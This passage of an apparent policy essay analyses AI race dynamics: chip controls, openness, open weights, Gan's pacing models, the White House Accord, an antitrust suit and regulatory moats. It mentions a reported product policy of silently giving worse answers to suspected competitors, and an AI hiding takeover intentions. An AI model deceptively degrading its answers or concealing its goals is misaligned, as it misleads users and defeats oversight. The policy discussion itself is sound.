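An international project would avoid some of these problems if the main rivals joined it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes steps toward one. States would first regulate training runs according to the computing power used, requiring risk assessments, advance approval and reports on data centre use. An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, no state could import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Finally, the United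 States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private partnership.

The chips give other countries a reason to accept inspection, an incentive the Baruch plan of 1946 lacked. But China might reject a partnership led by the United States, as Stalin rejected that plan. The offer of chips will also be worth less to China as it learns to make its own.

A secret project outside the merger would restart the race, so inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips are and how they are being used in the largest data centres. No agency has the power to find this out today, and the leading American companies have not merged.

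### Protecting a lead

Governments can also try to keep the present leader ahead, as Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a developer with a lead of a year or two can use some of that time to work on safety, but has to hurry if its lead is only a month or two. He also wanted American laboratories to guard their models and methods much better, since theft can quickly wipe out a lead.

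The United States already limits sales of advanced chips to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants stronger enforcement of such controls and more intelligence about foreign AI projects. It also recommends offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from risky projects, more American chip production, and easier immigration for talented researchers.

These measures widen the gap between countries but not between American companies. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were close enough that one model release could change which was ahead. If either stopped for six months, it would fall behind the other within weeks and could use up all or nearly all of its lead over China. A national lead therefore gives a company time for safety work only if its domestic competitors slow down too.

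Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, objected in 2018 to treating AI as a race for strategic advantage. They warned that this framing could encourage haste and discourage cooperation even if nobody was racing, and that an actual race would make accidents and conflict more likely. A country that hears that its rival plans to stay ahead permanently has a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust any later offer to slow down together.

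How much this objection matters depends on what China would do without the controls. If it would race anyway, the controls prevent little cooperation and may gain some time. If it mainly wants useful products, as Kyle Chan told Congress, the controls could turn a commercial contest into a military one. A growing lead also makes a stronger case for preventive war than a steady one, and chip controls could make the lead grow because each generation of models needs more chips than the last.

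Export controls don't need the rival's consent, but officials still have to trace chips that pass through dealers in other countries and notice when a foreign company rents computers it could not buy. Better security doesn't need a treaty either, and it reduces misuse by keeping criminals from getting stolen models. But the more secretive a laboratory becomes, the harder it is for a rival or an outside evaluator to see whether it is keeping a promise to slow down.

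### Complete and immediate publication

Open publication narrows leads. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom wrote that it was plausibly good for developers to share their safety techniques and goals. He worried more about them sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities, because this could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrived. A developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slowed it down. But he also thought openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits.

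Bostrom was unsure whether openness would speed up research. One developer that chose to publish would probably help the whole field, but a rule that made everyone publish might slow it down, because companies invest less in ideas they can't keep to themselves. They would still have some reasons to invest, since copying takes time, which gives an inventor a brief head start, and the best researchers prefer employers who let them publish. He counted slower progress as a cost in the short and medium term, but someone who mainly fears accidents might welcome it.

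Gan reached a more favourable conclusion about an ideal form of openness, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability. Suppose one of three equal laboratories does extra research. Keeping the results secret would improve its chance of winning the prize, but if its rivals get them on the same day, its chance stays at one in three.

Publication also makes the laboratory take into account all the danger its work creates. All three laboratories now share one frontier, so extra work by one moves it a third as far as the same extra work by all three. One laboratory's extra work therefore brings a third of the benefit of finishing sooner and a third of the added hazard. The trade-off is the same for one laboratory as for the whole industry, so each chooses the pace that a common rule would set.

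Real releases differ from this ideal in three ways:

- They come late. In Gan's main scenario, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 1.08, so a laboratory that publishes six months late can still have odds 1.6 times as good.
- Laboratories keep some research private, and they have a reason to hurry with that part.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

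Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Partial openness evens out developers' progress but leaves the last step private, so a developer can still win by taking that step recklessly. Under complete openness, a reckless step helps every developer equally. But complete openness would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to establish that a laboratory had withheld nothing. OpenAI's 722 mathematical papers, for example, came from a model that outsiders had never seen.

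The hazard in Gan's model is loss of control over AI. The model doesn't include misuse, which publication would probably make worse, or war.

### The dispute over open weights

The open models of 2026 are even further from Gan's ideal. A company that releases a model's weights publishes a finished product, often months after its rivals reached the same level, and does not have to explain how it trained the model.

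In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour of open-weight AI. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year. Some officials in the Trump administration dislike open weights because the best ones are Chinese, though they have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

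Alexander criticised OpenAI's plan to be open in 2015 but has since become neutral. He says he once expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to require enormous computing power. People who download a model can use it but can do little to advance the frontier, so open weights add many users but few developers.

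He also thinks governments can safely wait to respond to criminals who use open models, because the criminals would do visible damage first and governments would then act. An AI planning to take over would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people have to prepare for that danger in advance. He acknowledges a serious counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the time AI makes attackers twice as effective and the time it makes them a thousand times as effective. A ban passed after the first disaster also would not remove the models that people had already downloaded.

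In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suspects both sides of arguing from self-interest. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains if many companies train models and none is large enough to design its own chips, and academics such as Artzi need open models for their research. Artzi also works for Google DeepMind and deliberately doesn't discuss Google. Self-interest explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI signed the letter.

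Artzi also asks who will pay for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and electricity. If open models are partly copies of closed ones, the closed laboratories are paying for much of their development. If the Chinese state is subsidising open models, their future depends on Chinese industrial policy. In either case, one country's policy on open weights might not change the number of open models much.

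### A common limit on speed

In summer 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AIs above a specified capability level.

Gan models a different kind of limit, one that fixes the share of computing power each laboratory may use to make its AI more capable. In the model, three racing laboratories each use 50 per cent, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a single rule that served their joint interest, each would use 0.06 per cent, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

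A share of 0.06 per cent is very close to a ban. It cuts research computing by a factor of about 800, but the period becomes less than four times as long, for two reasons. In the model, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses, so research starts out only about 29 times slower. The laboratories' total computing power also doubles every six months, so after 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start.

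The low risk comes from what researchers learn about safety in the meantime. In the model, what they learn cuts the danger from a system of any given capability to 21 per cent of its original level after 18 months, and to about 0.3 per cent after 69 months. That is a lot to expect of safety research. If researchers learned nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger, and the laboratories would have no reason to slow down, even if they all did so together. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody knows how to make such systems safe, would not accept the 6 per cent figure.

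The model also omits a foreign rival that keeps developing AI for the whole 69 months. If the rule could delay AI by no more than 12 months, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47 per cent. China is now six or seven months behind, which is less than the 12-month delay, although Chinese companies might also slow down without American models to copy.

If racing at full speed carried a risk of only 25 per cent, a common rule would cut it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

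### Why one careful laboratory is not enough

The table shows the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario if one laboratory or all three keep to a limit. Without a limit, the chance is 75 per cent.

| Share of computing power spent on capability | Only one laboratory keeps to it | All three keep to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Each laboratory creates a third of the hazard. If one almost stops and the other two carry on as before, about two-thirds of the hazard remains, and the chance of catastrophe is 61 per cent. But the other two slow down somewhat in response, which lowers the chance to 57 per cent. The careful laboratory gives up most of its chance of winning the prize and achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

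A promise by all three laboratories would be no better without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, but a racing laboratory would accept that month only if it reduced the hazard by about 8.3 points.

A limit on computing power that applies to all developers needs close inspection. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. A limit on capability would be easier to check for released models, but inspectors would also need access to the models that companies use internally.

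The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could make American companies pace their work "with essentially no further preparation". In its worked example, outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government caps it. The group judges that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent.

### The White House Accord

The American government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed on dates for these controls at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

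| Layer | Its task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
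| Committee of the board | Oversee the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. It does not change the number of developers or the gaps between them. Gan expects it not to slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from hurrying as before.

The audits could still make accidents less likely if they lead companies to do more for safety. In the model, laboratories that must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety still run a 54 per cent risk when they race, but only 4 per cent under a common rule. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the laboratories would lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit by going faster.

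Gan doesn't try to model how good the audits will be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so a dangerous fault shared by several systems would have several chances to get past an auditor. The companies also don't have to publish the results. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can pace themselves more easily if they learn quickly about one another's hidden progress, which confidential audits would not help them do.

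The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation. They also report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has passed laws for validating AI auditors. But compulsory audits would still let each company choose how fast to develop AI.

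### Antitrust law

Companies that agree on a common limit by themselves may break the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei's essay of 12 September, and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

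The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In Gan's model, their position would permit restraint by one laboratory, which achieves little, and a government rule, which achieves a lot. It would rule out a private agreement, which would probably not hold anyway.

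Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. American law already lets courts weigh the benefits of some joint research and standards against the harm to competition. Gan thinks his results support treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Companies that meet regularly to discuss safety could also discuss prices.

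### Whether limits protect the companies already in front

Rules that slow the race may also keep newcomers out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" around their business, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Smaller laboratories had already complained in August that the government was keeping its framework for frontier models private, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) after officials met the largest companies at the White House.

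Konwinski fears that a few companies will end up deciding who may do frontier research. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but he thinks the company should never have been the one to decide. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* takes a similar position on speed, stating that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI rather than any single laboratory or company.

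The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to companies that are already very large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating only frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from five to ten firms in the United States. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model would not have to comply. This answers the objection for most small companies, but not for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. If compliance cost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be 2 per cent of a $1 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $200 million one.

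The effect on competition also depends on what the rule limits. If every laboratory may spend the same share of its computing power on capability, the largest stays ahead because it still spends the most. A cap on capability lets the other developers catch up, because the leader has to stop at the cap. This makes domination by one company less likely, but all the developers may be level by the time the government lifts the cap. Lifting it suddenly would start the kind of close race that the cap was supposed to prevent, so the government would have to raise it gradually as safety research advanced.
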